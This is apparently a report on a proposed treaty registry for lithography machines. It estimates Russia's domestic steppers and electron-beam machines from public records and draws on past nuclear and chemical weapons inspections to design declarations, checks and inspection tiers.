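| 1 | Imported immersion scanners in a 28 nm plant | Up to about 1.6% of 2025 world sales from a plant sized for Russian demand | Three to five years for a new plant; about a year if the building is ready | 300 mm clean rooms, then scanner deliveries |
| 2 | Packaging of foreign dies | None without dies; one stepper could serve about 190,000 chips a year | Months, if a packaging line exists | Shipments of unpackaged dies and fast memory |
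| 3 | Repair of imported machines | Small at 130 nm; larger if the skills extend to immersion scanners | Little or none, because the work is already under way | Purchases of lasers, lenses and stages |
| 4 | Multi-patterning on 130 nm steppers | Under 0.5% of 2025 world sales from 25 machines | One to three years | Deposition tools, measuring instruments and extra masks |
| 5 | Analog and photonic chips | Close to none for training large models | Many years | Results on large models rather than small image sets |

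Repair and packaging would give the least warning, because neither requires a new factory and both use equipment with many ordinary purposes. Packaging ranks second by effect because its potential contribution is so large, although a state without access to foreign dies would gain nothing from it. An inspector who learned that Russia was importing unpackaged AI dies should immediately rank packaging first.

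The warning time for the 28 nm route depends on which building the scanners go into. Volga would have to start from an empty site, while NM-Tech's FAB-300 is already under construction. Inspectors could visit FAB-300 to check whether its clean rooms are ready and which machines they are meant to hold. They would learn more about Russia's future AI chip output this way than from another test of the 130 nm prototype.

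## Estimating how many machines exist from public records

A treaty body needs its own estimate of how many machines a state has before inspectors visit any site, so that it can judge whether the state's declaration is plausible. For Russia in November 2026, public records support an estimate of one 130 nm prototype, two electron-beam machines, and between one and four complete 350 nm steppers. The stepper range is wide mainly because reports conflict on whether ZNTC has already delivered a 350 nm machine.

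### The procedure

An analyst can make the first estimate in five steps:

1. List every organization that could build, pay for, supply, buy or house a machine, along with its parent companies.
2. Collect the records on each one and save copies, because web pages disappear.
3. Grade each record by who made it and why, and trace press reports back to their original source.
4. Where records conflict, write down every reading that fits them all, and the fact that would settle the matter.
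5. Write down a lower bound, an upper bound and the reasons for each.

Listing parent companies helps to avoid counting one order several times. www1.ru's *With a resolution of 350 nm* (March 2025) named the chipmaker Mikron as a possible customer for the 350 nm stepper. Later reports name Otraslevye Resheniya, a power-electronics company, or just the Element group. Mikron and Otraslevye Resheniya both belong to Element, so the three names probably refer to one order. Mapper, the other reported customer, belongs to the Astron design bureau, which is part of the holding Shvabe, owned by the state corporation Rostec, and a report could use any of these names. Mapper was also founded as a subsidiary of the Dutch company Mapper Lithography, which developed electron-beam machines, so a search for "Mapper" and "lithography" also returns machines unrelated to ZNTC.

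Tracing reports to their source shows how many independent accounts there are. In September 2026 the technology site iXBT reported the plan to deliver a stepper to Mapper, but credited CNews, so the two articles count as one source. If each report has a 20% chance of being wrong, three independent reports would all be wrong only 0.8% of the time, while three retellings of one report would all be wrong 20% of the time. The picture with the iXBT article isn't evidence, because it was generated by an AI model.

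The lower bound counts only machines that at least one good record shows to exist. The upper bound is the largest number that could exist given known limits such as build time, orders and the supply of lasers. The reasons for each bound matter as much as the numbers, because whoever revises the estimate needs to know which new facts should change it.

For a larger group of machines, two separate lists can suggest how many are missing from both:

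total ≈ machines on list 1 × machines on list 2 / machines on both lists

Suppose analysts found 12 imported machines in customs records and 10 in job advertisements and research papers, with 4 on both lists. They would estimate the total at 30 (12 × 10 ÷ 4). The method assumes that being on one list doesn't make a machine more likely to be on the other. If both lists draw on the same news site, they overlap too much and the estimate comes out too low. The method could help check the estimate of 25 to 40 imported machines in Russia, but it wouldn't work for domestic machines because there are too few of them.

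### What each kind of record can prove

Four grades are enough for the records. Grade A covers signed records with legal or financial consequences for the parties. Grade B covers records that people make to get work done, such as transport requests. Grade C covers makers' and researchers' descriptions of their own work, and images that show only a machine's surroundings. Grade D covers announcements, accounts from unnamed sources, and retellings.

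| Record | Grade | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| State contract | A | Someone has agreed to pay for a defined machine by a certain date | Whether the contractor builds it |
| Acceptance certificate | A | The customer accepted a defined piece of work | Performance, if it covers only one stage |
| Penalty | A | The contractor missed a deadline | The cause of the delay |
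| Transport tender | B | The owner has, or soon expects to have, something to move | Whether it works, and often where it is going |
| Customs data | B | A machine or part crossed a border | What the buyer did with it |
| Supplier's sales | B | How many machines the parts could equip | How many parts are spares |
| Equipment catalogue | C | A maker offers this type of machine | How many exist, and their measured performance |
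| Research paper | C | Someone has built and measured a part | Whether a whole machine exists |
| Patent | C | Someone has worked out a design | Whether anyone has built it |
| Satellite image | C | A building, its power supply or its construction | Which machines are inside |

The grades describe how reliable a record is, and a reliable record may still reveal little about how many machines exist. The ministry's August 2026 certificate, for example, is good evidence that a 130 nm prototype exists but not that it prints 130 nm features.

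State contracts are the best place to start in Russia. According to the trade journal electronics.ru, the ministry funds the development of chipmaking equipment mainly through these contracts, with more than 110 billion roubles budgeted over three years. Most civilian projects should therefore have a state contract, although work for a defence fund, such as the Fillit project, may not.

Later changes to a contract can also show whether a project has ended. *Создателя российского литографа на 130 нм оштрафовали на 139 млн рублей*, an iXBT article on the penalty against ZNTC, reports that the parties revised the 130 nm contract in October 2026. The ministry now pays 80% of a stage's price in advance, and ZNTC agreed to return 124 million roubles of an advance for the fourth stage. An analyst can conclude that a fourth stage exists and that the ministry had already paid for some of it, so the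 August certificate didn't mark the end of the project.

Catalogues need more caution. Frontier India's *Russia Unveils Domestic 350-nm Chip Lithography Machine in Industrial Catalog* reports that Russia's state industrial catalogue (GISP) lists the 350 nm stepper as RAVC.442174.002TU. State-owned companies often use the catalogue to choose equipment for publicly funded projects, so makers have a commercial reason to be listed. ZNTC declared the machine's Russian origin, and no one has independently checked how much of it Russian companies made. The machine reportedly went into production in 2024, but ZNTC finished developing it only in spring 2025, so the 2024 date probably refers to the prototype.

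Frontier India also gives an alignment error of about 90 nm, which other press accounts of the stepper leave out. This is about a quarter of the smallest feature size, within the traditional allowance of a third. A registry could enter it as a reported value and note that the measurement method is unknown.

Customs records would miss the program's most important shipments, because Russia and Belarus belong to the same customs union and parts sent from Planar's workshops in Minsk to Zelenograd need no customs declaration. The records could still show a lens or sensor arriving from China.

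Sales records for key parts can fill some of that gap. Each 130 nm stepper needs a 193 nm laser, and the third stage of the contract produced two of them. If those are the only suitable lasers, Russia can't have more than two working 130 nm steppers of its own.

Patents and papers are most useful for finding people and organizations to add to the list. Satellite images can show a new factory under construction, but they may not reveal the 350 nm stepper, which weighs only 3.5 tonnes and fits in an ordinary clean room.

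### What Russia has restricted since 2022

Russia's customs service stopped publishing detailed trade statistics in April 2022. When it resumed in 2023, it gave totals only for broad groups of goods. Other rules introduced in 2022 let buyers under sanctions keep some purchases off the public procurement site, and let companies withhold accounts and the names of owners and directors. The accounts would have been useful because a 50% advance on a 350 nm stepper is 196 million roubles, enough to stand out in a small company's books.

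Many of these rules allow secrecy but don't require it, and much information can still be found. The European Union imposed sanctions on ZNTC in February 2025, but journalists could still report the terms of its ministry contracts in late 2026. Detailed customs records also leak or are sold through commercial databases. A Ukrainian news site used declarations from 2023 to trace imports of ASML parts, after the official statistics had become less detailed.

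Patent records and research papers are still mostly public, though Russia can classify individual inventions and institutes can stop publishing sensitive results. Foreign companies take most of the satellite images that outsiders use, so Russia can't easily restrict access to them.

An analyst should note each year which of these sources are still available. Otherwise, if ZNTC's tenders vanished from the procurement site in 2027, a later reader might conclude that ZNTC had stopped building machines.

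### Has ZNTC delivered a 350 nm machine?

In August 2026 CNews wrote that ZNTC had begun serial production of the 350 nm stepper and had handed it over to Otraslevye Resheniya. In September CNews reported, citing sources close to the company and the ministry, that the first serial machine would go to Mapper in December and the second to Otraslevye Resheniya. ZNTC declined to comment, and neither Mapper nor Element replied. By November there was no news of a handover to Mapper, which is consistent with the December date.

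The August claim is weaker than it appears. CNews made it in a background paragraph of an article about the 130 nm machine, as something it had already reported. In September 2025 CNews reported that ZNTC would supply a machine to Otraslevye Resheniya, but wrote in the headline that Russia had begun supplying its own machines. According to www1.ru, the two companies had signed a contract for supply, installation and commissioning. Most likely, CNews later treated the signing as a delivery.

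Another possible explanation is that someone counted the prototype as a delivery, because it may have been tested at Mikron, a company in the Element group. Tom's Hardware's *Russia develops its first chipmaking tool* quoted the deputy industry minister, Vasily Shpak, as saying that the first machine was in tests on a production line in Zelenograd, where Mikron has its factory. If the tests took place there, an Element company has already had the prototype on its premises. Mikron's director, Gulnara Khasyanova, later said in September 2025 that her company had worked with ZNTC on the machine's printing process and that it met the requirements of the development contract.

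At least four readings fit both reports:

| Reading | Likelihood | Complete machines, apart from Mapper's | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNews mistook the 2025 contract for a delivery | Most likely | 1, the prototype | The delivery record for the Otraslevye Resheniya contract |
| An Element company has the prototype | Quite possible | 1, the prototype | The prototype's serial number and location |
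| Otraslevye Resheniya has received documents or some parts | Possible | 1, the prototype | Shipping papers and an inventory |
| Otraslevye Resheniya has a machine that ZNTC doesn't count as serial, such as a second prototype | Unlikely | 2 | Sight of both machines on the same day |

The machine for Mapper may also be complete, since ZNTC would have to test it before a December delivery. The conflict changes the total by at most one machine, but it matters more for locating the machine, because inspectors who accepted the August report would expect to find a finished machine at Otraslevye Resheniya and might treat its absence as a violation.

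### What the 18-month build time implies

The 18 months that ZNTC allows between the advance and delivery give a rough check on the reported dates:

| Known date | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025: ZNTC is still negotiating its first sales | Add 18 months | No delivery before about September 2026 |
| September 2025: Otraslevye Resheniya signs its contract | Add 18 months | Delivery around March 2027 |
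| December 2026: Mapper is due to receive its machine | Subtract 18 months | Advance paid around June 2025 |
| April 2026: ZNTC has two commercial contracts | Add 18 months | No machine from a later contract before about October 2027 |

The first two results are evidence against an August 2026 delivery to Otraslevye Resheniya, which would have come only 11 months after the contract. To meet that date, ZNTC would have had to start work before the customer signed or build much faster than it promises.

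If Mapper paid in June 2025, as in the third result, its order came three months before the one that the press presented as the first. That is possible, because TrendForce reported in April 2025 that the machine already had orders, and ZNTC keeps its contract details confidential. Alternatively, ZNTC may have begun the first serial machine without an advance. It may also have redirected a machine it was building for Otraslevye Resheniya, since December 2026 is 15 months after that contract. The dates of the two advances would probably show which explanation is right.

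At the ExpoElectronica trade fair in April, Dmitry Kalbazov, who heads production of electronic equipment at ZNTC, spoke of two commercial contracts, according to CNews. If he was right, there should be no more than two commercial machines before October 2027. The total could be higher if ZNTC built machines without orders or had a military order that Kalbazov left out.

Build time also links the number of machines in the workshop to the number that ZNTC can deliver:

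deliveries per year = machines under construction / 1.5

With two machines under construction at a time, ZNTC can deliver about 1.3 a year. If the 130 nm stepper takes as long to build, supplying 20 of them over five years would require six under construction at any time. That expansion would be visible in hiring, laser orders and Planar's workload long before the last machine was ready.

### How much Mapper would use its stepper

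Mapper's factory has about 70 specialists and makes MEMS (tiny mechanical sensors and similar parts). Its wafers are 100 mm across, smaller than either size in ZNTC's throughput figures, so the time per wafer needs a separate estimate.

ZNTC's figures of 43 and 63 wafers an hour work out at 84 seconds for a 200 mm wafer and 57 for a 150 mm one. By area, the larger wafer holds about 65 fields and the smaller one about 37. The difference of 27 seconds for 28 fields suggests just under a second per field, plus a fixed 23 seconds for loading and alignment. A 100 mm wafer holds about 16 fields:

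23 seconds + 16 × 0.94 seconds ≈ 38 seconds

The machine could therefore expose about 94 such wafers an hour. Mapper can process 5,000 wafers a year. If each needed 20 exposures, the work would take about 1,060 hours, or 12% of the year. MEMS parts usually need fewer exposures, so the true share is probably lower. The earlier estimate of a quarter of the year is too high for this factory because it assumed 200 mm wafers.

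Mapper therefore has no need for a second stepper at its present size. If records showed a second one going there, an analyst should look for a planned expansion or another company using the address. Mapper and Astron are taking part in a state project to make infrared sensors for drones and thermal imagers, with a target of about 11,500 detectors a year by 2028. The project could explain an expansion and any reluctance to admit visitors to the factory.

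The factory's output hardly matters for AI. 5,000 of its wafers have the same total area as 1,250 wafers of 200 mm. At 130 nm, those would provide at most 19 H100-equivalents, at 67 wafers each. At 350 nm, only about a seventh as many transistors fit in the same area, so the total would be fewer than three. An analyst should therefore record the uncertainty about Mapper's machine and move on to more important sites.

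### The tender that revealed the electron-beam machines

The tender to transport ZNTC's electron-beam prototypes appeared in June 2026, two months after www1.ru listed the machine as still in development. CNews reported the tender in July.

The tender was good evidence because it sought a carrier, and a carrier needs to know what it will be moving. Still, a tender alone doesn't prove that a machine is finished or that the journey took place. An owner can invite bids early, cancel the move or send a machine in pieces. ZNTC's director, Kovalev, settled the number by confirming that there were two prototypes. An analyst would need the transport contract and the delivery note to establish the movements.

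According to the Ukrainian news outlet 24 Канал, the documents specified a journey of 2,000 km from Zelenograd, but the exact destination was secret. By road, that is roughly the distance to Tyumen, just beyond the Urals. The figure could also be a maximum distance or the total for several trips, so it doesn't identify a city.

24 Канал suggests that Russia may want to keep important equipment far from its borders and that chips from the machine will probably go into missiles, but it offers no evidence for either idea. MForum.ru has a simpler explanation, that the machines were going to factories for tests, which fits Kovalev's account of a test program lasting until autumn. Knowing that a distant factory tested a machine would still be useful, because that factory may become the first customer.

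The published accounts of the tender also don't settle the wafer size, the measured accuracy, or whether the machines would come back. This creates a risk of double counting. If one analyst recorded two machines in Zelenograd in May and another recorded the same two in the Urals in September, the registry could list four. Serial numbers or a rule that every sighting needs a date would prevent this.

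The price of the 350 nm stepper includes delivery, so ZNTC will probably have to hire a carrier for that machine too. A tender to move a 3.5-tonne optical machine from Zelenograd to Mapper's factory would be better evidence of the December delivery than another report from unnamed sources.

### Four common errors

Counting announcements can easily overstate the number of machines. In February 2026 the first deputy prime minister, Denis Manturov, said that Russia would master the production of 130 nm lithography equipment that year, according to www1.ru (2026). Four days later www1.ru (2026) reported plans for Orel-7, the proposed X-ray machine. Anyone who counted both would have added two production machines, but the first is still a prototype and the seminar programme from ИФП СО РАН describes the second only as a "project vision".

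A single machine can also appear in public records as new several times. Officials and the press announced the 350 nm stepper when it entered tests. In September 2024 www1.ru's *In the future, it is planned to reach a topology of 90-65* (2024) reported the industry minister's statement that the first industrial sample had appeared that year. In March 2025 Technopolis Moscow, the special economic zone that hosts ZNTC, announced the machine again in *The first Russian photolithograph with a resolution of 350 nanometers was created* (2025). All these announcements are consistent with one prototype. A registry entry also needs a street address, because Technopolis Moscow has several sites around the city and Mapper's factory is in the zone too.

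The third error is to treat a node label, such as the 150 nm target for ZNTC's electron-beam machine, as a measured capability. Reports can also pair a node label with the wrong technology. Xataka On's *Russia Strikes Back* called the 350 nm stepper an EUV machine and said that a 130 nm EUV prototype would follow by 2026. A registry that relied on this article would list Russia as having EUV lithography, although the stepper uses light with a wavelength of about 355 or 365 nm.

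A lack of news can also lead to an undercount. In May 2026, an analyst relying on the latest news would have recorded no complete electron-beam machines at ZNTC, a month before the tender to move them. When a project is in development and there is no recent information, the analyst should record a range for the number of machines. For ZNTC's machine, the range would have run from zero to an upper bound based on how many prototypes the contract required.

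### Sample entries for Russia

The entries below are current as of November 2026. A complete machine has all the parts it needs to print a pattern, even if its performance is unproven. Confidence is high if both a grade A or B record and a named person support the claim that the machine exists or has reached the stated stage, and medium if only one does. It is low if the entry depends on unnamed sources, retellings or guesswork.

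| Machine | Complete machines | Stage | Place | Main evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 nm stepper, prototype | 1–2 | Prototype, tests complete | Zelenograd; exact site unconfirmed | Statements by ZNTC, Mikron and the ministry | Medium on number, low on exact place |
| 350 nm stepper, for customers | 0–2, with two on order | Serial machine | ZNTC or Planar until delivery; then Mapper and Otraslevye Resheniya | Contract of September 2025; Kalbazov's statement | High on the Otraslevye Resheniya order, low on Mapper's |
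| 130 nm stepper | 1–2 | Prototype, performance not verified | ZNTC, Zelenograd | Acceptance certificate of 7 August 2026; Kovalev's statement | High |
| 150 nm electron-beam machine | 2–3 | Prototype, accuracy not reported | Unknown; previously Zelenograd | Transport tender; Kovalev's confirmation | High on number at ZNTC, low on place |
| 90 nm scanner | 0 | Concept | None yet | Industry minister's statement of September 2026 | Medium |
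| 11.2 nm EUV machine, including Fillit | 0–1 | Laboratory part | IPM RAS, Nizhny Novgorod | Research papers; press report on Fillit | Medium |
| Multi-beam electron machine | 0 | Laboratory part | Unknown | Press report of the team's claims | Low |
| Orel-7 X-ray machine | 0 | Concept | Planned for SKIF, near Novosibirsk | Seminar programme; statements by its developers | High |

The registry should give the reasons for each range next to it. For the 350 nm prototype, the lower bound is one because several officials described tests of it. The upper bound is two, which allows for a second prototype because ZNTC built two units of its electron-beam machine. For the serial steppers, the lower bound is zero because no one has confirmed a finished one, and the upper bound is two because there are two known contracts. Adding the bounds gives a total range of one to four machines.

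The upper bound for the 130 nm stepper comes from the two lasers. There is probably only one machine, because the contract papers give a price for a single machine and Kovalev speaks of a single prototype. There may be a third electron-beam machine at NPP ESTO, if that company's project is separate from ZNTC's. The EUV range allows for an unannounced Fillit demonstrator, because a defence research fund pays for the project.

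The registry should have separate entries for Belarus, because Planar may keep test machines or unfinished units in Minsk. Almost all the published records come from the Russian side, so the registry should list the number of complete machines at Planar as "unknown" until someone has searched Belarusian contracts and tenders as thoroughly as Russian ones.

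## Declaring, checking and updating a small program's baseline

Registry staff can compare the state's declaration with an outside estimate, but the comparison can mislead them. They may doubt an honest declaration because the records behind it are poor, or trust a false one because it fits what they already believe. Inspectors of nuclear, chemical and biological programs have faced both problems.

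### What a state would declare

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997, gives each new member 30 days to submit its first declaration. The member lists the location and quantity of its chemical weapons, and any plant that has made them since 1946. It also lists civilian chemical plants above certain levels of output. Because the declaration goes back to 1946, a state can't avoid questions by closing a plant just before it joins. Some members needed longer than 30 days. The United States filed its declarations on civilian industry about three years late because it first needed laws requiring companies to report.

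A lithography declaration could follow the same plan, with 90 days to prepare it:

| Part of the declaration | Contents |
|---|---|
| Complete machines, including prototypes | Serial number, model, wavelength, numerical aperture (NA), field, wafer size, place and owner |
| Capability | Finest pattern printed, overlay and how the builder measured it, wafers per hour at a stated dose |
| Projects | Contracts, stages, contractors and planned sites |
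| Places | Workshops, test rooms and the premises of former makers |
| Key parts | Lasers, lenses and wafer stages made, bought, installed, kept as spares or scrapped |
| Customers | Orders, dates of advance payments, deliveries and exports |
| Past machines | Machines sold, dismantled or lost, with their last known place |

Every entry in the baseline should describe the situation on the same date. Otherwise a stepper that moves from ZNTC to Mapper in December could appear twice or not at all.

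The treaty should also require states to keep a machine's papers for as long as the machine exists. Nuclear safeguards agreements require only five years. ZNTC signed its contract for the 130 nm stepper in December 2021, so under a five-year rule it could discard the earliest papers in December 2026.

### Testing a declaration against past production

The inspection of South Africa's first nuclear declaration is the best example of checking whether a declaration left anything out. South Africa signed a safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in September 1991 and listed its nuclear plants and material the following month. Until then, according to the IAEA, inspectors had checked that such lists were correct and assumed that they were complete. The IAEA's member states asked for South Africa's list to be checked for completeness as well.

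According to an account published by PNNL, an American national laboratory, the central question was how much material South Africa's enrichment plants had ever produced. South Africa first offered the operating records of one closed plant. According to the IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992), the inspectors considered this insufficient and obtained the accounts of both enrichment plants, import records, and electricity data going back to 1980. They sampled the records at random, then studied the periods when output had risen or fallen.

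Their main test was a balance. Enrichment separates uranium atoms without creating any, so the amount of uranium-235, the isotope that bombs need, should be the same before and after:

uranium-235 fed in = uranium-235 in the product + uranium-235 in the leftovers + losses

The two sides didn't match for either plant. Poor bookkeeping was a plausible reason, because the managers considered the leftover uranium nearly worthless and hadn't measured it carefully. After four more visits, the inspectors had explained most of the difference at the plant that made bomb-grade uranium, according to the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993). They also worked out how much the plant could have produced, and the declared amount was consistent with that.

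The declaration of material was sound, but the first check had not revealed what the material was for. In March 1993 South Africa's president announced that the country had built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them before signing the agreement. Officials had finished destroying the program's documents the day before his announcement. In 1992 the inspectors had visited Vastrap, a military site in the Kalahari desert, and reported no evidence of nuclear tests. South Africa had never tested a bomb there, but it had dug two test shafts at the site in the 1970s.

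If the registry covered only complete machines, a state with an unassembled immersion scanner could truthfully declare that it had none. Declarations therefore need to cover projects and past machines too.

Lithography has no equivalent of uranium that inspectors can follow through a factory, but they can balance the parts that every machine needs:

lasers made or bought = lasers in machines + spares and test units + lasers exported or scrapped

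In Russia, for example, if inspectors found one of the two 193 nm lasers in ZNTC's stepper and the other at NM-Tech, they could account for both lasers with a single machine.

Counting lasers is easier than measuring uranium but less conclusive, because an undeclared workshop could make more lasers. The method is also less useful for the 350 nm stepper, because solid-state lasers have many other uses. Electricity records helped in South Africa, but inspectors would learn little from them about a stepper in a busy factory. Serial numbers would help more. South Africa's engineers had logged how they built each bomb, and inspectors matched the numbers on surviving components to those logs. A registry could require a similar log for every lithography machine, starting with the prototype.

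### When the first declaration is false

Much of the equipment that inspectors monitored in Iraq had civilian uses, as steppers do. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) had to make sure that Iraq didn't use such equipment to rebuild its long-range missiles or its chemical and biological weapons.

Iraq took two years to accept the monitoring plan, then offered its old reports as its first declaration. UNSCOM rejected them and received new declarations in January 1994. According to the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1994), UNSCOM combined the new declarations with its own inspection results to decide which sites and equipment to monitor. Teams visited the sites to establish a baseline and plan the monitoring. By October 1994 UNSCOM envisaged a written protocol for each of about 155 sites, based on the figures in the United Nations' *Report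 of the Secretary-General on the Status of the Implementation* (1994).

The missile teams had also put tags on more than 1,300 missiles and installed over 50 cameras. They measured and photographed the main parts of each type of missile so that later inspectors could tell whether a missile had been modified. Photographs of a stepper's lens, stage and laser would serve the same purpose.

UNSCOM planned to recheck up to 10% of the tagged missiles up to three times a year. If it chose them at random each time, its chance of finding a single modified missile within a year was at most:

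1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27%

The chance of finding at least one of ten modified missiles was about 96%. Sampling is therefore good at detecting large-scale cheating but poor at detecting a single case. A small lithography program has so few machines that inspectors can check all of them.

In June 1995 UNSCOM reported that it had a good overall picture of Iraq's missile and chemical programs, although Iraq's account of its biological work was still not credible, according to *'Good overall picture' provided of military weapons capabilities*. Two months later Iraq withdrew its biological declaration and admitted that it had made biological weapons. UNSCOM's *Chronology of Main Events* records that Iraq also admitted more progress on long-range missiles and handed over large numbers of documents that had been hidden on a chicken farm. In October the United Nations (1995) acknowledged that UNSCOM would have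 to revise some of its assessments.

In autumn 1994, UNSCOM tried to account for the equipment and growth media (nutrients for culturing bacteria) that Iraq had acquired. According to the Federation of American Scientists, this strengthened UNSCOM's suspicion that a factory called Al Hakam made biological weapons. Interviews with more than 50 Iraqis followed. For lithography, purchases of lens material and precision stages could provide a similar lead, even if a state claimed to have lost its records.

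First declarations under the Chemical Weapons Convention have also been incomplete. Libya declared a stock of mustard agent after joining in 2004 but left out some filled munitions. A new government declared them after the fall of Muammar Gaddafi in 2011; inspections had not revealed them. Syria joined in 2013, declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and then amended its declaration repeatedly as inspectors questioned it.

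These cases differ from a lithography treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires members to destroy their chemical weapons, so the list of declared weapons should shrink to nothing. Lithography machines would stay legal and in use, and their owners could improve them. Iraq had lost a war, and the Security Council had given UNSCOM powers that no state would grant voluntarily. UNSCOM also had 133 staff in New York, Bahrain and Baghdad in mid-1994, all working on one country.

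A baseline also goes out of date when inspectors leave. Inspections in Iraq stopped in 1998 and resumed in November 2002 under a successor body. According to the Acronym Institute, the inspectors then had to establish a new baseline at every site they revisited by identifying what each building was for and rechecking the tagged equipment. A lithography treaty should require the same after any long break in access.

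### What to do about a gap

Registry staff should date and seal their own written estimate before the state submits its declaration. This stops them from adjusting the estimate to fit the declaration and keeps the state from learning which machines the staff already know about.

They should then compare the two accounts machine by machine, because comparing only totals could miss an undeclared machine. The estimate for Russia is one to four complete 350 nm steppers, so a declaration of two would fit that range even if Russia had left out a third machine.

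| Gap | Possible innocent reason | First step |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer machines than the lower bound | The state counts only machines that have passed their tests | Ask about the specific machine that is missing |
| More machines than the upper bound | Outsiders missed some | Visit them, and find out why the estimate was too low |
| Right number, different place | A recent move | Ask for the delivery papers |
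| More key parts than machines need | Spares and test units | See the parts |
| Worse performance than reported | The press exaggerated | Watch a test print |

For a test print, inspectors could bring their own mask, watch the operator expose a wafer, and measure the result. An operator who wanted the machine to look worse could slow the stage or misalign the layers, but would find it much harder to disguise the wavelength, the numerical aperture of the lens or the presence of water beneath it. Inspectors should therefore base important decisions on a machine's design rather than its test results.

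A state should have about 60 days to answer a question and a year to resolve the matter with inspectors. In South Africa, explaining most of the uranium discrepancy at the main plant took about a year. If a gap remains after that, the registry should mark the entry "unresolved" and show both figures rather than an average, which nobody would believe is the true number of machines.

The treaty should also let states correct their declarations without penalty in the first year. Otherwise, an official who finds a forgotten stepper in a storeroom has a reason not to report it. After the first year, a late entry should lead to an inspection, but it should count as a violation only if there is evidence that the state hid the machine deliberately.

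### Whether to include small programs

In 1974 the IAEA began offering states with little to declare a near-exemption called the small quantities protocol, which suspended most of the detailed safeguards procedures. According to the Arms Control Association, a state qualified if it had no more than 1 kg of plutonium, or no more than set, larger amounts of uranium, and kept none of it in a nuclear facility. The state didn't have to report the material it held. The IAEA says the protocol's purpose is to reduce the burden on states with little or no nuclear activity.

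The protocol had an obvious flaw. The IAEA couldn't easily confirm that a state was below the limit, because the state neither reported its holdings nor accepted inspections. In 2005, when 76 states had such protocols in force, the IAEA's Board of Governors decided that this was a weakness. The IAEA's *The Standard Text of Safeguards Agreements* (2006) sets out three changes:

- States must submit a first report on their nuclear material, and tell the IAEA as soon as they decide to build a facility.
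- The IAEA may carry out inspections.
- A state with an existing or planned facility can't have the protocol.

The Board kept the lighter treatment, and states may still file one combined report a year. But the Board had to ask each state with an old protocol to accept the new terms through an exchange of letters, as the IAEA explains. A lithography treaty could avoid this by letting members update the rules for everyone at once.

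The comparison with lithography is imperfect. Nuclear material can be weighed, but a limit based on what a machine can do requires technical judgement. Most states with a small quantities protocol also had no nuclear industry, whereas even a small lithography program has engineers trying to improve its machines.

There is still a good case for exempting programs below a capability line. Twenty-five Russian 130 nm steppers would add less than 0.04% to 2025 world AI chip sales, and inspecting them would leave less time for immersion scanners. Inspections are also expensive. UNSCOM and the IAEA spent $55.2 million on their work in Iraq by the end of 1993, including $13 million for removing nuclear fuel. Secrecy may matter more than money. Mapper, which is due to receive a 350 nm stepper, is taking part in a project to make infrared sensors for drones. If Russia refused to join in order to keep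 such work secret, inspectors would lose access to FAB-300, the plant NM-Tech is building for 28 nm chips, and that plant matters far more for AI.

The burden of declaring can be kept small. Russia's whole program fits into about eight entries, and a yearly form doesn't require cameras or a permanent office. The declaration could also leave out what a customer makes and restrict who may see the address. A visit to a military supplier would still reveal something, whatever the form omits.

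The argument for recording every program is that it gives early warning and a known starting point. If a state first appeared in the registry when it built an immersion scanner, inspectors wouldn't know whether the machine was its first or its third, who had made the lens, or how many more lenses the same workshop could supply.

The press may not always provide the warning that a registry would. CNews reported the acceptance of Russia's 130 nm prototype in the month it happened, without any treaty, but it relied on contract records that Russia could restrict, and a defence research fund is paying for Russia's EUV demonstrator. A more serious objection to the registry than existing press coverage is that readers may mistake an unchecked entry for an established fact. Each entry should therefore state whether inspectors have seen the machine.

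The small quantities protocol suggests a practical reason to record all programs. To confirm that a machine is below a capability line, inspectors need its wavelength, NA, wafer size and location. Those facts make up most of a light entry, so a verifiable exemption would save very little work.

The light entries should cover domestic builders rather than every old stepper. The registry can list the established suppliers' immersion and EUV scanners individually and cover their older machines through refurbishers' sales reports.

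### Three levels of attention

The Chemical Weapons Convention separates the duty to declare from exposure to inspection. For one group of industrial chemicals, a plant must be declared if it makes more than 30 tonnes a year, but it faces routine inspection only above 200 tonnes. A lithography registry could use three tiers:

| Tier | Projects covered | What the state does | What inspectors do |
|---|---|---|---|
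| Light entry | Those without a complete machine, and machines limited to 250 nm or coarser | Declares once and reports changes within 60 days | Visit only to resolve a question |
| Yearly update | Complete machines that print finer than 250 nm | Updates the full declaration every year | Visit once to set the baseline, then at least every three years |
| Inspection | Any project after one of the events below, where the table requires it | Also gives notice of moves and upgrades | Check every machine each year, with tags and test prints |

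The 250 nm line is a judgement. It keeps the 350 nm stepper in the lightest tier and puts the 130 nm machine under yearly review. Four events would move a project up:

| Event | New tier | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A prototype that uses 193 nm light and immersion | Inspection | It could lead to 28 nm production, where domestic machines could begin to matter |
| An EUV demonstrator that prints a pattern on a wafer | Inspection | It proves that the source, mirrors, mask and resist work together |
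| A serial order for production at 65 nm or finer | Inspection | It shows that a customer trusts the machine enough to pay |
| An export | Yearly update, or inspection if the buyer's state is outside the treaty | The machine leaves the state that declared it |

States should report the first two events in advance, when someone signs the contract for the machine. The revised small quantities protocol similarly requires states to report the decision to build a facility rather than its completion. For serial machines, reporting at the time of order would give inspectors more than a year to prepare for the delivery, given ZNTC's 18-month lead time.

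In the wording of the events, "EUV" should cover a range of wavelengths that includes Russia's 11.2 nm design. A "65 nm order" should refer to the process the customer intends to run. Otherwise, a state could sell a 90 nm scanner to a factory that planned to make 65 nm chips by exposing each critical layer twice, without the sale counting as a 65 nm order.

An EUV demonstrator seems a reasonable trigger, even though chipmakers began high-volume production with EUV only in 2019, 13 years after the first prototype. A state that follows a proven route might need less time, and inspecting one extra machine each year adds little work.

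Projects should also be able to move down. In South Africa, the IAEA and the government agreed to consider the test shafts useless once restoring them would be harder or more expensive than digging new ones. A registry could apply the same standard to a dismantled lithography machine. Destroying a stepper's projection lens would probably meet it, but removing the laser wouldn't, because the owner could install another.

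### Russia in the first year

If Russia joined in November 2026, none of its domestic projects would start in the inspection tier:

| Project | Starting tier | First question | What would move it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 nm stepper | Light entry | Does Otraslevye Resheniya have a machine? | An export |
| 130 nm stepper | Yearly update | What overlay has ZNTC measured, and where are the two lasers? | An order for a 65 nm process, or an export outside the treaty |
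| 150 nm electron-beam machine | Yearly update | Where are the two prototypes? | An order for a 65 nm process, or an export outside the treaty |
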